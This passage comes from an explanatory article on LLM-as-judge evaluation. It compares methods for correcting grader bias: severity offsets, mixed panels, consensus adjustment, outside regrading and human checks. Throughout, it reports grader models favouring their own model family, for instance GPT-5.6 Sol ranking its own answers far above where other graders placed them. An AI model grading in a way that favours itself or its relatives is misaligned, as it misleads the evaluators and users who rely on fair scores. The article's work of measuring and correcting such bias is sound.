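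If a problem has a = 1 and b = 0.5, and a candidate has an ability of 1, a grader of average leniency should give a y of 0.5, which is an expected score of 62%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most lenient of *GIM*'s five graders, γ is +0.56, so the expected score is 74%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the strictest, γ is −0.54 and the expected score is 49%. Subtracting γ brings both back to 62%. The graders' average scores differed much less than in this example, by 8.2 percentage points at most, probably because many scores were close to 0 or 100%, where a change in log odds has little effect on the score.

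All five graders marked answers from 53 configurations, most of them a particular model at a particular reasoning setting. Once the graders' offsets are known, an evaluator can grade a new model with any one of the five and still place it on the common scale. When *GIM* tested this on the 53 configurations, no configuration ranked more than three places from its position under the full panel. To use a sixth grader, the evaluator would first have to find its offset by calibrating it on the same problems.

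A grader's offset is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it cannot remove a bonus that only some candidates receive. In the invented example, grader A's marks average 71, grader B's 66 and grader C's 76. The estimated offsets are 0, −5 and +5, and subtracting them leaves all three 4-point bonuses in place. An evaluator who then used only grader A would still give the candidate from A's own family 4 extra points.

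*GIM* has no term for model family, and three of its five graders (two Gemini models and Gemma 4 31B) come from Google. If each of those three gave Google's models 4 extra points, the panel's average for those models would rise by 2.4 points. The individual rankings include examples of graders placing their own family's models both higher and lower than other graders did. Google's graders placed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on its high reasoning setting, 27th, 28th and 30th, while the other two graders placed it 31st and 32nd. But GPT-5.4 Mini placed itself 32nd on the same setting, lower than any other grader did.

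A regression can also include a term for the bonus that graders give their own family, as Awuni and colleagues' does. The evaluator can then subtract the estimated bonus, as long as graders from several families have marked the same answers. A single term for all families would subtract too much from some and too little from others, since the bonuses Awuni and colleagues found ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

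### Adjusting graders towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, corrected each grader by pulling its verdicts towards the average of all the graders. They had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 prompts, and turned each grader's choices into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, a winner gains more points when the win was less expected:

**new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)**

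Beating an equal opponent (a result of 1 when 0.5 was expected) is worth 16 points when K has its usual value of 32. *UDA* trains a small neural network to choose a new K for each comparison and to soften the result. The network receives measures of how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the grader would have written. If a grader picks an answer very similar to its own, the network might reduce K to 10 and the result to 0.7, making the win worth only 2 points.

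Training the network needs no human labels, because its target is the average of the ten graders' ratings. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 100 new prompts that people had also judged. The network raised the average correlation between a single grader's ratings and the human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, but the unadjusted average of all ten graders' ratings reached 0.89. An evaluator who can run ten graders should therefore average their ratings, and the network is useful mainly when fewer graders will mark the new answers.

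*UDA* assumes that the graders' biases mostly cancel out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may strengthen a preference that most graders share. The shared preference for markdown would be an example. A family with several graders also has more influence on the average. Three of the ten graders were GLM models from Zhipu AI, where Zhang was an intern. If every grader gave its own family 4 extra points, the average would rise by 1.2 points for the GLM models and by 0.4 for a family with one grader.

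Ratings that agree more closely with each other are not necessarily better. When Zhang and colleagues removed the comparisons with the grader's own answer, the ratings agreed with each other slightly more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51.

*CoEval* makes a similar assumption when it gives more weight to graders that agree with the rest. Six graders that gave random marks did no harm when added to a panel of four, because random marks never form a consensus. But when five graders with the same systematic error were added to four competent ones, the five formed the consensus and the ranking was reversed.

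### Regrading with an outside grader

An evaluator who has used one grader can give the same answers to a second grader whose model family is not in the comparison. The candidates do not have to answer again, so this adds only one more round of grading. The second ranking has no bias toward the grader's own family, and comparing the two rankings gives an estimate of the first grader's bias. *VoxMem* did this for Gemini.

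*DistressBench* regraded its answers with a new panel of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna. All three are outside graders for the models from Meta and Anthropic. The new panel was stricter by 0.045 on average, but the rankings correlated at 0.996 and no model moved more than two places. Meta models still took the top three places. The regrading is better evidence that Muse Spark did not owe its lead to a Meta grader than the rescoring was, because both panels had three members and used the same voting rule. It is less informative about Google's models, because both panels included a Google model.

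The two graders may disagree because of a difference in skill instead of favouritism, especially when the outside grader is weaker. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reduces this risk by using an outside grader of similar size. In its test of a dental hygiene coach, Gemma 4 31B is the neutral control for Qwen 3.8 27B and Granite 4.2 30B, which are both related to the coach's underlying models.

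### Human checks on close calls

Experts rarely have time to judge every answer, but they can settle the comparisons that graders leave in doubt. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric, the answers that changed places were similar in quality, so expert time is most useful on close cases. A leaderboard can have many of these. In *DistressBench*, only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically significant, so it groups the 25 models into 12 bands. Two bands contain seven models each, with scores less than 0.03 apart.

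In the statin case, comparing every pair of candidates would take physicians about 600 hours. Comparing two candidates on all 620 questions, with one rating per question, would take about 21 hours. If the two were equally good, the win rate would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 620), or 2 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% would be fairly clear evidence that one is better.

The grader's own scores are not enough to decide which comparisons are close. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other graders gave them 4.7. An evaluator with only Sol's ranking would see Sol well ahead of the mid-ranked models and send none of those comparisons to a physician. A second grader helps here too, since any candidate on which the two strongly disagree also needs a human check.

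The experts also have to judge answers from the candidates in question. *DistressBench* tested its panel against 2,908 judgements by clinicians, and the panel's average kappa with each clinician was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. But the answers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek models, and none came from Meta, so we can't tell from this test whether the panel was fair to the top three models.

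### How the methods compare

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-family exclusion | Favour for the grader's known relatives | The grader's other errors, including favour for models trained on its answers | No extra grading, but no result for the family | Readers need to know how the excluded models did |
| Mixed panel | Part of each family's bonus, and biases in opposite directions | With three graders, a third of each bonus; preferences that most graders share | One round of grading per grader | Some families have more graders, or more biased ones |
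| No grader marks its own family | The whole bonus for known relatives | Differences in severity | The same as a mixed panel | The graders differ in severity and nobody corrects for it |
| Rescoring without the family's grader | The same bonus, as a check afterwards | Effects of the voting rule; bias in the rubric | Almost nothing if the verdicts are on file | Too few unrelated models to measure the normal fall |
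| Offset for severity | General strictness or leniency | The family bonus | Several graders for calibration, then one | The grader has no offset, or favours its family |
| Consensus adjustment | Preferences peculiar to one grader | Preferences of the majority | A full panel for training, plus each grader's own answers | Most graders make the same mistake |
| Regrading with an outside grader | Favour for the first grader's relatives | The outside grader's own errors and preferences | One more round of grading | No outside grader is accurate enough |
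| Human checks on close calls | Grading errors in the comparisons checked | Errors everywhere else | About 21 hours for two candidates and 620 questions | The bias is so large that the comparison does not look close |
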